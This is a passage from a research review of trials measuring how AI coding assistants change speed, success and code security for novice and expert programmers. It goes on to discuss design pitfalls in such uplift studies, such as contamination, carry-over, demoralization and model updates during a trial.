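Mousavi and colleagues then reopened 38 of the saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It fixed the encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and the missing server check in 42%. For OAuth, it recommended storing secrets more carefully but never mentioned the three missing protections. A non-expert who knew only to ask "is this secure?" would have got real help with JSSE, but advice that left out serious problems with OAuth.

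Copilot did not make people more confident overall. Across the two tasks, people believed that 31 of the 44 solutions they wrote with Copilot were secure, and the same number of the 44 they wrote without it. Fewer people recognised that their code was insecure when they had used Copilot (3, compared with 8 without it), but the researchers found no significant effect.

Later work supports only part of what Perry found. Developers overestimate the security of their code with or without AI, and most later experiments have not found that assistants make code less secure. Jost and colleagues cite a trial by Sandoval and colleagues in which students with AI produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without it, and another by Asare and colleagues in which Copilot users wrote more secure code on the harder problem. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali,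 Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) reports that Zare and Assal found Copilot generally had no effect on code security for either novices or experienced developers.

### Each person as their own comparison

The Copilot experiment had a within-subject design, so differences in speed between people largely cancel out. Differences in difficulty between the tasks do not. Subtracting each group's average time with Copilot from its average time without gives:

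JSSE with Copilot, OAuth without: 62 − 14 = 48 minutes saved

OAuth with Copilot, JSSE without: 26 − 23 = 3 minutes saved

Neither figure is a good estimate, because OAuth takes longer with or without Copilot, which inflates the first figure and shrinks the second. Because the two groups are the same size, averaging the figures removes the difference in difficulty and gives 25.5 minutes. This equals the average of the 12 minutes saved on JSSE and the 39 saved on OAuth. If only one group had been tested, everyone would have used Copilot on the same task, and no analysis could have separated the effect of Copilot from the difference in difficulty.

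The gain in precision can be large. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's results in the two conditions. If results vary equally in both, the variance of the estimated effect, compared with a between-subject study of the same number of people, is:

within-subject variance / between-subject variance = (1 − ρ) / 2

With ρ = 0.5 the ratio is a quarter, so 44 people would give as precise an answer as 176 people who each worked in one condition. Mousavi and colleagues gave up this advantage in their main analysis by examining each task separately, so every comparison is between two different groups of 22 people. This kept the statistics simple, and they lost little when comparing completion because everyone finished the JSSE task.

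Carry-over, the effect of the first task on the second, is harder to deal with. If people are five minutes faster on whatever they do second, counterbalancing cancels the effect, because each condition comes second equally often. But it doesn't cancel an effect that depends on which condition came first. Suppose watching Copilot write Java teaches people enough to save 10 minutes on the task they then do alone, while working alone first teaches them nothing useful. Half the unassisted attempts come second, so the unassisted average falls by 5 minutes and the measured time saving is 5 minutes too small.

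Carry-over could also have occurred in other ways in this experiment. After each task, participants reported in a survey whether they had solved it securely, which may have made them think harder about security in the next one. Both tasks also shared a two-hour limit, so spending longer on OAuth left less time for JSSE. Researchers can check for such effects by analysing only each person's first task, but that discards half the data and makes the study a between-subject comparison.

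### Changing a large program that someone else wrote

The security tasks came with a small skeleton program. In ordinary work, people often have to change a large program they have never seen, where misunderstanding one file can cause an error in another. In *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code*, Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026) asked ten advanced students, all with some industry experience, to repair user registration in an unfamiliar 35,000-line shopping application, which required changes to five files. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without ChatGPT running on GPT-4o, and both groups could search the web.

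Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.52, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The fastest person worked without ChatGPT and finished in 29 minutes after two web searches. The three successful ChatGPT users took 48 to 137 minutes.

Afterwards, participants answered questions about the program and sketched its main parts and how they connected. Two researchers used the answers and sketches to rate each person's understanding as high, medium or low, looking for a correct overall picture and accurate detail, such as naming the right functions. One participant's sketch showed every key component, while another's omitted many and had some wrong connections between the rest.

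Each group had one high rating, three medium and one low. In both groups, the person with the high rating finished and the person with the low rating failed. Among people with medium ratings, two of three finished with ChatGPT and none of three finished without it. Anderson and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may let people with a partial understanding finish a change they would otherwise fail to make. This is a plausible explanation of uplift for non-experts, but it is based on only six people.

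The recordings are more useful than the totals because they show how a hidden error develops. One participant asked ChatGPT how to link two functions. It recommended calling one of them directly, based on a wrong assumption about what that function did. The participant made the change and considered that part finished. They noticed a problem only when they later tested the application, and they spent about an hour looking for the cause. They asked ChatGPT for help in several ways but never questioned the original assumption.

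Another participant misunderstood how the web page communicated with the rest of the program and described it to ChatGPT that way. ChatGPT then gave advice based on the same misunderstanding. When a third participant changed the wrong function, ChatGPT kept repeating its original, correct advice until the participant understood it. An assistant can sound equally sure whether its advice is right or wrong.

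Several participants also left passwords unprotected. They knew the application was fictional and said they wouldn't normally do so. This is a reason to be cautious about security scores from any laboratory task, since some flaws reflect how seriously people take the exercise rather than what they know.

### Handing the code to another developer

Even code without a security flaw can cause trouble later if nobody else can work with it. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the code-quality measure the study used, and three of his co-authors work for Equal Experts, a software consultancy.

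In the first phase, participants added a feature to a recipe website written in Java. Those who preferred to use AI did so, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and the others worked without it. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting programs to 75 new developers, who had to extend them without AI. The work took place in late 2024 and early 2025, before coding agents were common.

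The new developers took a median of 136 minutes on code written with AI and 173 minutes on code written without it (p = 0.56). The confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-written code. Code quality afterwards was similar, at 8.49 and 8.44 on CodeScene's ten-point scale, and automatic tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups.

The study found no sign that AI-assisted code was harder for another developer to take over, but the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a moderate disadvantage. The second phase had 75 participants rather than the 128 the researchers wanted, which left only a 17% chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2). The researchers also randomized who received which program, but not who had used AI to write it, and developers who like AI may write different code even without it.

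The study provides even less evidence about code by non-experts. Most of the people who wrote its code were experienced, and the researchers passed on only programs that met a set of acceptance tests. The most worrying code from a non-expert passes such tests but has errors they don't cover. A missing certificate check, for example, wouldn't be revealed by how quickly developers can extend the code, or by CodeScene's score, which is based on patterns that make code hard to read.

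Two participants show how much the results can depend on the person using the AI. One, a professional who rated their Java as beginner level, used the AI as much as they could and submitted 10,788 new lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a styling library. Their program had the second-highest quality score in the first phase. The other hadn't written Java for 15 years but had 30 years of experience in software. They hardly changed the AI's code by hand, but repeatedly had to point out poor code and dead ends before it produced something better. Someone without that experience could have typed the same corrections, but might not have known when they were needed.

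## How the gain varies with programming experience

Experience could make a coding assistant either more or less useful. An experienced programmer can recognise bad code and tell the assistant to fix it, but a beginner has more to gain from an assistant that writes the code. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on how AI is changing software engineering, compares several well-known studies and concludes that gains are greatest on well-defined tasks and among people who know less about the code, and that experts working on familiar code may lose time. The studies differ in too many ways besides experience to establish this conclusion, though it may be true.

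"Experience" can mean familiarity with programming, the subject, a particular program's code or AI tools, and most studies measure only one of these.

### Children learning Python

Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, taught Python to 69 learners aged 10 to 17 who had never written text-based code. Half could use a tool running on OpenAI's Codex that turned written descriptions into code. All had beginner-level documentation and feedback from remote instructors.

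The three-week course began with a session and a test in Scratch, a language in which children build programs from blocks instead of typing. In the seven Python sessions that followed, learners did 45 tasks that involved writing a program, and after each one they modified some code by hand. They then took two tests without Codex, one straight after the course and one a week later.

With Codex, learners completed 15% more tasks, scored 80% higher and took 43% less time. Scores rose much more than completion, so Codex mainly made the work more correct. But much of that improvement was probably Codex's own performance. In an earlier study, Codex outperformed most students on typical first-year programming exam questions, and these tasks were for children.

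Unlike the programmers in the Trio study, these learners did no worse afterwards than the unassisted group. They modified code by hand equally well and scored about the same on the first test. A week later they scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The modification tasks may have helped by making them read and work with the code Codex had given them.

Among learners with higher Scratch scores, those who had used Codex did significantly better on the test a week later. So even among beginners, those who already knew some programming may have benefited more. But the test measured what they had learned, so it doesn't show that they gained more while using Codex.

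### Building an app without seeing the code

Coding agents have since let people build entire applications without writing or reading code. In this practice, called vibe coding, the user describes a program, tries the result and asks for changes.

Much of the evidence about non-programmers using AI coding assistants consists of individual accounts and surveys. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how one person built and corrected an app for managing school trips, entirely in Romanian. The paper says this "proves" that the tool can let non-programmers get the apps they need without expert help, but one success can't show how often others would fail.

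*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, including non-coders, novices and professionals. All three groups reported similar views of the code's quality, but this is weak evidence that the quality was similar, because non-coders have little basis for judging it. The survey concludes that vibe coding has let more people create software without giving them the expertise to evaluate the results. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) judged that non-professionals would probably struggle to build complex software by vibe coding, but it observed only experienced developers using the tools of 2025.

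In a more controlled study, reported in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) asked 100 university students to build small web applications with Claude Sonnet 4. The students had all taken an introductory computer science course, so they were not complete beginners, but the platform hid the code from them. They explored a working example, then had to reproduce it or add features by prompting. The average score was 45% of the maximum.

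Students who knew more computer science scored higher (r = 0.39), and so did better writers (r = 0.29). Together, the two skills accounted for about 21% of the variation in scores. After the researchers adjusted for general reasoning ability, the correlation with computer science knowledge remained clear (r = 0.28, p = 0.005), but the correlation with writing skill was weaker (r = 0.19, p = 0.07).

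Nobody could use programming knowledge to read or repair the code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that studying computer science may teach a structured way of thinking that helps people specify programs. Neither this explanation nor BCG's similar idea of an "engineering mindset" has been tested.

The study had no unassisted group, so it can't show who gains most from an agent. Students who knew more computer science did better with the agent, but they would presumably have done better without AI too, and their advantage might even have been larger.

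Students who used language models more often did worse (r = −0.26). They also tended to write worse essays (r = −0.28), which may explain part of the result. The standard formula for adjusting a correlation between x and y for a third variable, z, gives:

r adjusted = (rₓᵧ − rₓ𝓏 rᵧ𝓏) / √[(1 − rₓ𝓏²)(1 − rᵧ𝓏²)]

= [−0.258 − (−0.282 × 0.290)] / √[(1 − 0.282²)(1 − 0.290²)] ≈ −0.19

The correlation between frequency of AI use and vibe coding score, adjusted for essay grade, has a p-value of about 0.06, so frequent use may not be harmful. But frequency of use is clearly a poor proxy for skill with AI. The quality of the students' prompts, as graded by an expert who had not seen the resulting applications, predicted the vibe coding score much better (r = 0.48).

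The trial by Balepur and colleagues seems to contradict the finding about computer science. On the first task, students with a coding agent did equally well whether they knew little or a lot about web programming, while among students with the restricted chatbot, the more knowledgeable ones did better. This looks like strong evidence that agents remove the advantage of experience.

However, nearly everyone with the agent scored highly, which left the better programmers little room to show an advantage. The task also came with a written list of requirements, and about 79% of the prompts to the agent copied from it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues provided no such list because they wanted to test whether people could describe a program themselves. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that programming knowledge matters less when someone else has written down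 exactly what the program should do.

The agent evened out the quality of the pages made by students in Balepur's agent group, but those who knew more about web programming still understood their finished code better and were better able to explain it.

### Freelancers and company developers

Two of the most widely cited studies of working programmers tested GitHub Copilot when it mainly completed code as people typed. One of them, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), recruited 95 freelancers in May and June 2022 and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sells Copilot.

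All participants had to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and the researchers paid them according to how fast they finished. The 35 people in each group who completed both the task and the survey took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

Peng and colleagues report that less experienced programmers benefited more. In their analysis, each additional year of professional experience reduced the time saved by about 8 minutes, but the p-value was 0.06. People who programmed for more hours a day saved more time (p = 0.02), which suggests the opposite if daily practice counts as experience.

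Gains measured in minutes will also be larger for beginners if they work more slowly without Copilot, even when it cuts everyone's time by the same proportion. If that cut is 56%, someone who would need 240 minutes alone saves 134, while someone who would need 100 saves 56.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of developers doing their ordinary work. It combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Between 2022 and 2023, the companies randomised who got Copilot, or who got it first. Two of the researchers worked for Microsoft.

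The outcome was the number of completed pull requests, which are code changes that a developer submits for review. Copilot increased this number by 26% among people who used it, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Cui and colleagues left out a fourth experiment, which Accenture had abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of participants. Including it would reduce the estimate to 21%.

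Developers could be compared by experience only at Microsoft, where they were split by job level and at the medians for time since hiring and previous output.

| Microsoft developers | Gain in pull requests, lower group | Gain in pull requests, higher group | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the company | 39% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Job level | 40% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Previous output | 33% | 24% | 0.65 |

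The paper's abstract says that less experienced developers had greater gains. All three comparisons are in that direction, but none is statistically significant, and they overlap because many recent hires are also junior. When developers are compared by time at the company, the p-value implies a confidence interval for the difference that runs from a gain 15 points smaller among recent hires to one 67 points larger.

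Time at Microsoft is also a poor measure of programming experience, since a recent hire may have worked elsewhere for 20 years. Recent hires are, however, less familiar with Microsoft's code. If they do gain more from Copilot, that may be because it helps people write code for a system they don't yet know. This would suggest that Copilot can help non-experts who already program, but it would be weak evidence about people who can't.

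Recent hires were also more likely than long-serving developers to try Copilot (82% compared with 72%) and to keep using it. The analysis counts anyone who tried Copilot as a user from then on, even if they stopped, so its estimate for long-serving developers may be smaller than the effect on those who continued.

### Experts working on their own projects

The evidence that AI slows experts down comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers working on mature projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers did 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7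 Sonnet.

Allowing AI increased the time a task took by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Peng's freelancers underestimated their gain, putting it at 35% when the measured gain was 56%. People can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much time AI saves them, so their impressions are a poor substitute for measurement.

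The slowdown does not show that programming experience makes AI less useful. These developers were experienced programmers, but they also knew their projects very well, worked on mature code and had only moderate experience with AI. Any of these could have contributed to the slowdown. The trial included no beginners, and the same projects and tools might have slowed them down even more.

The result is also out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time taken by 18% among the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% among the new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

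METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part than before because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. The study was therefore more likely to miss the people who rely on AI most and may gain most from it.

Those who did take part could choose which tasks to submit, and between 30% and 50% said they held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three:

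saving on all ten tasks = (7 × 10% + 3 × 90%) / 10 = 34%

saving if the developer submits only the first seven = 10%

Randomisation can't correct this, because the three most informative tasks never enter the experiment. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI. If these were the longest tasks, the average recorded time without AI would be too short and the time saving would look smaller. Others ran several agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task took.

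METR thinks AI was probably speeding up these developers by late 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, yet their estimated time saving was smaller than that of the returning developers. The confidence intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be chance, but the results don't support the idea that people gain less on established projects they know well.

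METR is considering a trial with fixed tasks, which would prevent developers from holding tasks back. The trial would still exclude people who refuse to work without AI. Studies of non-experts may also lose these participants as more non-experts get used to having an assistant.

### Success rates in Claude Code

Companies that sell coding agents have far more data than any trial. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that, in sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups had a success rate within seven percentage points of software engineers'.

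Anthropic couldn't ask users whether the software worked, so it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge from the transcripts whether users had achieved what they set out to do. A stricter measure, "verified success", also required firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, saved changes to a project or explicit confirmation from the user. Anthropic also used the model to infer users' occupations from clues such as file names and vocabulary, which was possible in about 70% of sessions.

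On the strict measure, people in software occupations succeeded in 34% of sessions that produced code, and everyone else in 29%. At least partial success was almost equally common, at 89% and 88%. A group seven points below the 34% for software occupations would have about a fifth fewer verified successes.

Some of the evidence used to verify success may favour particular occupations. Software engineers routinely run tests and keep a record of their changes, so their successes are easier to verify. Managers had the highest verified success rate, but Anthropic notes that they may be more likely to say when they are satisfied. Confirmation from a non-expert is also weak evidence that the code is correct. Developers in the security experiments often thought their insecure programs were secure, and a measure based on transcripts would have counted their satisfaction as success.

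Anthropic found a larger gap when it compared people by their expertise in the task, which the model rated on a five-point scale, separately from occupation. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert, while a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner.

| Rated expertise | Verified success | At least partial success | Troubled sessions abandoned |
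|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% | 19% |
| Intermediate and above | 28–33% | 91–92% | 5–7% |

The last column covers sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as failed tests or repeated attempts, and counts those that failed without producing any code. Its second row includes everyone rated above novice.

Anthropic concludes that knowing the subject matters more than knowing how to code. Thorgeirsson found that computer science knowledge helps, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Thorgeirsson's students all had the same tasks, which required no specialist knowledge. Claude Code users choose their own tasks, so an accountant can work on accounts, where knowing accounting rules may make up for not knowing Python.

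But the expertise ratings may partly reflect how well the session went. The model based its ratings on how precisely users gave instructions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Someone whose session goes badly may write vaguer prompts and receive more corrections, and so be rated a novice because the session failed. The rating and the outcome both come from the same transcript, so no adjustment can fully separate them.

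A more basic problem is that the records contain no unassisted group, so they can't show which group gained more, even if the 34% and 29% success rates are accurate. If engineers would have succeeded 30% of the time without Claude and the others 2%, the uplift would be 4 points for engineers and 27 for the others. If those rates were instead 10% and 25%, the uplift would be 24 points for engineers and 4 for the others.

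The users and tasks are also self-selected. Lawyers who find Claude Code useless can stop using it, and those who continue may choose tasks that suit their abilities. A lawyer's script to find missing clauses and an engineer's repair of a complicated payment system each count as one success.

When Anthropic compares expertise levels, it adjusts for the type and subject of the work, the month, the broad kind of occupation and the task's estimated price on a freelance marketplace. These adjustments help, but two tasks with the same estimated price can still differ greatly in difficulty.

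### Does AI reduce differences in skill?

Some evidence from outside programming suggests that beginners gain most from AI. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a study of customer-support workers in which AI raised productivity by 14% to 15% on average and by 34% among novices. A study of professional writing also found the largest gains among less skilled people. But Cui and colleagues cite research on entrepreneurs in which the most productive benefited more.

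For programmers, the belief mostly depends on comparing the three studies below.

| | Peng and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Freelancers | Company developers | Experts on their own projects |
| Work | One small, fixed task | Ordinary work | Self-chosen tasks in mature projects |
| Main tool | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | GitHub Copilot, 2022–2023 | Cursor with Claude, 2025 |
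| Result | 56% less time | 26% more completed work | 19% more time |

The percentages also measure different things. Finishing tasks in 56% less time means completing roughly 126% more of them per hour. Cui's 26% increase in completed tasks corresponds to only about 21% less time per task. But developers also spend time on meetings and reviews, so Copilot could save them a lot of coding time without increasing their weekly output much.

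Peng's freelancers averaged six years of coding experience, so they were not beginners either. Even if programming experience made no difference, the gap between Peng's large gain and Becker's slowdown could come from Peng's small fixed task, the size and standards of Becker's projects, or the different tools.

Comparing beginners and experts on the same task with the same tool would remove these differences, but the difficulty of the task could still produce a misleading pattern. Suppose a test gives scores from 0 to 10, and an assistant adds the equivalent of four points of ability to everyone:

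score = ability − difficulty + help, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 10 counted as 10

Let a beginner have an ability of 3 and an expert an ability of 8.

| Invented test | Beginner's score, without and with AI | Expert's score, without and with AI | Who appears to gain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty 0) | 3 → 7 | 8 → 10 | Beginner |
| Medium (difficulty 3) | 0 → 4 | 5 → 9 | Neither |
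| Hard (difficulty 8) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 | Expert |

The assistant gives both people the same help in every row, but the expert reaches the maximum score on the easy test (a ceiling effect) and the beginner stays at zero on the hard test (a floor effect). Balepur's first task resembles the easy test, at least for the students who had the agent.

To find out whether experience changes the gain, researchers would have to randomly assign AI to people at each level of experience, give them all the same tasks, and choose tasks on which nobody scores close to the minimum or maximum. They would also have to test the difference between the groups' gains directly. A significant gain among beginners and no significant gain among experts does not show that the gains differ, because the expert estimate may be less precise. BCG's trial came closest to this design, and on its coding task people who had never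 coded gained about as much from ChatGPT as competent coders did.

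## How the two groups can differ in more than AI access

Differences between the assisted and unassisted groups can arise during a study even when participants are randomly assigned. Unassisted participants may secretly use AI, become discouraged or get help from staff, and the developer may update the assistant partway through. The measured uplift then includes the effects of these differences as well as the effect of the AI. Recruiting more people doesn't fix this, because the new participants are affected in the same way.

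### Unassisted people who use AI anyway

Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher who expected more cheating in AI trials than in drug trials, especially when the unassisted group has internet access. The researcher pointed out that patients in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug, while anyone in a coding study can open a chatbot.

Contamination makes uplift look too small, and the size of the error is easy to work out. Let Δ be the true average gain from AI. Suppose a share c of the unassisted group secretly uses AI and gains as much from it as anyone else would. The unassisted average then improves by cΔ, so:

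measured effect = Δ − cΔ = (1 − c)Δ

In the first Trio pilot, 35% of the unassisted group used AI. At that rate, a true saving of 10 minutes would appear as 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 minutes. Detecting an effect 65% as large takes about 2.4 times as many participants (1 / 0.65²).

If researchers know c, the share of the control group that uses the assistant anyway, they can divide the measured effect by 1 − c to get the true effect. If only a share u of the assisted group uses the assistant, they divide by u − c instead, the same correction needed when a study measures the effect of offering the assistant. If u is 90% and c is 35%, a true saving of 10 minutes would be measured as 5.5 minutes.

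The correction assumes that people who cheat gain an average amount, but they may well gain more, because people who are stuck have the most reason to cheat. Suppose the 35% who cheat save 20 minutes each and the other 65% would save about 4.6 minutes each, so the average is still 10. Cheating then improves the unassisted group's average by 0.35 × 20 = 7 minutes, and the measured effect is 10 − 7 = 3 minutes. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 4.6 minutes, which is the correct average saving for people who obey the rule but less than half the average for everyone.

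If unassisted participants cheat on a later quiz, their scores rise, and the assistant appears to harm learning more than it does.

Logs can reveal that people in the unassisted group used AI when a finished program arrives in a single paste, or when the group's scores fall into two clusters with few people in between. Screen recording is more reliable. Paskov's interviewees also suggested blocking websites, lending participants restricted laptops and offering an "amnesty" after the study, in which people can admit to using AI without penalty.

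Some interviewees would then remove the people who broke the rule. If those people were mostly ones who had got stuck, removing them leaves an unusually strong unassisted group and makes uplift look too small. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and use the admissions to estimate c. Offering a prize for good work makes participants try as hard as they would in a real job, but it also gives the unassisted group a reason to cheat.

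### Search engines that include AI

Unassisted participants can now get AI help through web search without breaking a trial's rules. Google and Bing put AI-written answers on their results pages, so a person who searches for an error message may read an AI's explanation before opening any links. If BCG repeated its trial today and again let the unassisted group search the web, it would probably measure less uplift, even with the same version of ChatGPT. If everyone in the unassisted group got 30% of the assistant's benefit from search, the trial would measure a 10-minute saving as 7 minutes.

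Researchers can ban AI or give the unassisted group a frozen set of older resources. A ban lets participants use the live web, but they have to ignore AI answers at the top of search results. Researchers also have to define AI, and one interviewee pointed out that some software "used to be called AI but now it's no longer AI". Anand and Idan let their comparison group use manuals, articles, recorded training and discussions with peers but no language model, a rule that still allows articles written by one.

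A frozen set would contain copies of manuals, tutorials and forum answers from before a fixed date, on computers without an internet connection. Participants couldn't cheat through the browser, and studies years apart could use the same set, which would make their results easier to compare. But the researchers choose what goes in, so the assistant will look better if they leave out the page that explains a common error, and worse if they include a tutorial that solves the whole task.

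The two comparisons also measure different things. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes with the frozen set, 52 with current web search and 45 with the assistant. AI as a whole saves 15 minutes, but giving the assistant to someone who already has web search saves only 7. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites a definition of uplift studies that compares AI with "status quo tools", such as internet search. Under that definition, the uplift is now 7 minutes, and it will shrink as search improves, even if the assistant stays just as useful. A trial with all three groups could measure both savings, but would need about 50% more participants.

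### Giving up and trying harder

Participants know whether they have an AI assistant, so researchers can't hide the assignment as they would with a placebo pill. People who wanted the assistant and didn't get it may put in less effort, which *Principles and Guidelines* calls resentful demoralization. This makes uplift look too large. Others may work harder to prove they don't need AI, which the paper calls compensatory rivalry. This makes uplift look too small.

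Suppose 80% of the assisted group finish a task and 60% of the unassisted group would finish with normal effort, so the true uplift is 20 percentage points. The measured uplift doubles to 40 points if discouragement cuts the unassisted rate to 40%, and halves to 10 points if rivalry raises that rate to 70%. Researchers can't tell from the completion rates alone which of these happened.

Long idle periods and early exits suggest that people gave up, while skipped breaks suggest rivalry. The guidelines recommend logging active time, idle time and the number of revisions, and reporting results with and without an adjustment for time spent. The adjustment can remove part of the assistant's effect, because people may work longer when the assistant helps them past an obstacle.

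Assisted participants can also try harder because the tool is new or because they think the researchers expect them to do better. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers must decide whether this extra effort is a distortion or a normal part of using AI. Lasting enthusiasm would benefit an employer, but a two-hour experiment can't show whether the enthusiasm lasts.

Researchers can reduce these problems by keeping the groups apart and not telling participants which result they expect. For ethical reasons, the guidelines also suggest giving the unassisted group access to the AI after the study, which might reduce resentment as well. Graders have expectations too, so they should not know who had AI. Removing names from files is not enough, because a grader may still recognise an assistant's style from the comments in the code.

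### Losing a familiar tool or learning a new one

Even with normal motivation, people need time to adjust to the condition they are given. Let U be the time a task takes someone who is used to working without AI, and A the time it takes someone who is used to the assistant. Losing the assistant suddenly adds L minutes, and learning to use it adds K:

measured saving for regular AI users = (U + L) − A

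measured saving for people new to AI = U − (A + K)

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes for people used to working without AI and 40 minutes for people used to working with it. If regular AI users need 10 extra minutes when they work without it, a trial with them would measure a saving of 30 minutes. If newcomers to AI need 10 extra minutes when they work with it, a trial with them would measure a saving of only 10 minutes. Comparing people who are used to their own condition gives a saving of 20 minutes.

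All three figures can be useful. The 30 minutes is what a company loses on the day its AI service fails, and the 10 minutes is what new users gain on their first day. Reporting either figure as the tool's lasting benefit is misleading. The sudden loss of Claude probably inflated the Project Fetch result.

Testing participants over several sessions would help separate adjustment from lasting uplift. The gap between the groups should narrow among regular AI users as the unassisted group gets used to working without AI, and widen among newcomers as the assisted group learns the tool. A single short session can't show either trend, and most of the trials with non-experts had only one.

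Paskov's interviewees suggested measuring people's skill with AI before the study, balancing it between the groups, or training everyone first. How often someone uses AI is a poor measure of this skill, as Thorgeirsson's students showed. Anand and Idan define it more usefully as writing precise prompts and checking the answers. A short practical test of both would be better than asking people to rate themselves. The drawback of training everyone is that the result then applies to trained users, who may be rare outside the study.

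### Extra help, training and equipment

If only the AI-assisted group gets a lesson on prompting, the measured effect of the AI includes the effect of the lesson. BCG reduced this problem by giving both groups lessons of equal length. Anand and Idan varied the support within their ChatGPT condition, where some less experienced participants got a map of the main concepts, more study time or guidance on working with peers. Comparing these participants with other ChatGPT users shows what the support adds, while comparing them with people who had neither ChatGPT nor the support would mix the two effects.

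The two groups' software can also differ. If only the assisted group gets a modern code editor, some of its speed advantage may come from the editor. The guidelines recommend giving everyone the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the unassisted group.

Help from staff is harder to equalise, because people ask for it when they are stuck. If the AI works, the unassisted group gets stuck more often than the assisted group and so gets more help, which shrinks the measured uplift. Anthropic's hint to the unassisted robot-dog team had this effect. Conversely, enthusiastic staff can inflate the measured uplift by giving the assisted group a more thorough introduction.

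In the laboratory study by Romero-Severson and colleagues, help from experts could have favoured either group. Experts helped anyone who was stuck and gave guidance before a second attempt. Four unassisted people had failed their first attempt, compared with two who had ChatGPT, so the guidance probably favoured the unassisted group. But the experts could also help a ChatGPT user write another prompt, and the measured benefit of ChatGPT would then include the expert's skill at asking questions.

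The results don't show which effect was larger. The size of the final gap is also unclear, because the paper reports that one more unassisted person succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two of five, but gives the total as three. The gap was 40 percentage points if two succeeded and 20 if three did.

Researchers can write down in advance what help staff may give, and log each time staff give it. They can then treat a hint like a time limit, by censoring the time for that step. If a participant is still stuck on a step after 90 minutes and staff give them the answer, the researchers record the time as more than 90 minutes. The participant can then continue, and the analysis doesn't count the step as unaided work.

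Equal help can also change the result, as the syntax hints in the Trio study may have done.

### Advice that passes between participants

Unassisted people can benefit from AI without using it if an assisted colleague shares the AI's output or explains a solution. Like contamination, this spillover usually makes uplift look too small because it improves the unassisted group's results. If unassisted people receive a fifth of the benefit through their colleagues, a 10-minute saving appears as 8 minutes.

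Anand and Idan's comparison group could discuss the material with peers. Unless the researchers kept the two groups apart, an unassisted student could have learned something from a friend who had just asked ChatGPT. A rule against using language models wouldn't prevent this. Possible signs of such sharing are identical code in both groups, or unassisted participants improving most when they know many assisted ones.

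Spillover can also inflate measured uplift. If assisted programmers in a company produce more code and their unassisted colleagues have to review it, those colleagues have less time for their own programming. The gap between the groups then widens partly because AI has slowed the unassisted group. The near-collision in Project Fetch was a more unusual example of spillover.

Romero-Severson and colleagues kept participants apart, which works for a short experiment. In a workplace, researchers can assign whole teams instead of individuals, so that people talk mostly with others in the same condition, but this leaves far fewer independent units to compare. Scheduling the groups at different times also reduces contact, but people in the later group may hear about the task from the earlier group.

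### A model that changes during the study

An AI company can update a model while a trial is running. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, said a model had begun refusing more requests and its earlier version was no longer available.

A model update during the study can bias the result in either direction, because it may improve the model's answers or make it refuse something participants need. Suppose the assistant saves 15 minutes before an update and 5 minutes after it, and half the participants take part in each period. The study would measure an average saving of 10 minutes, which is not the saving from either version.

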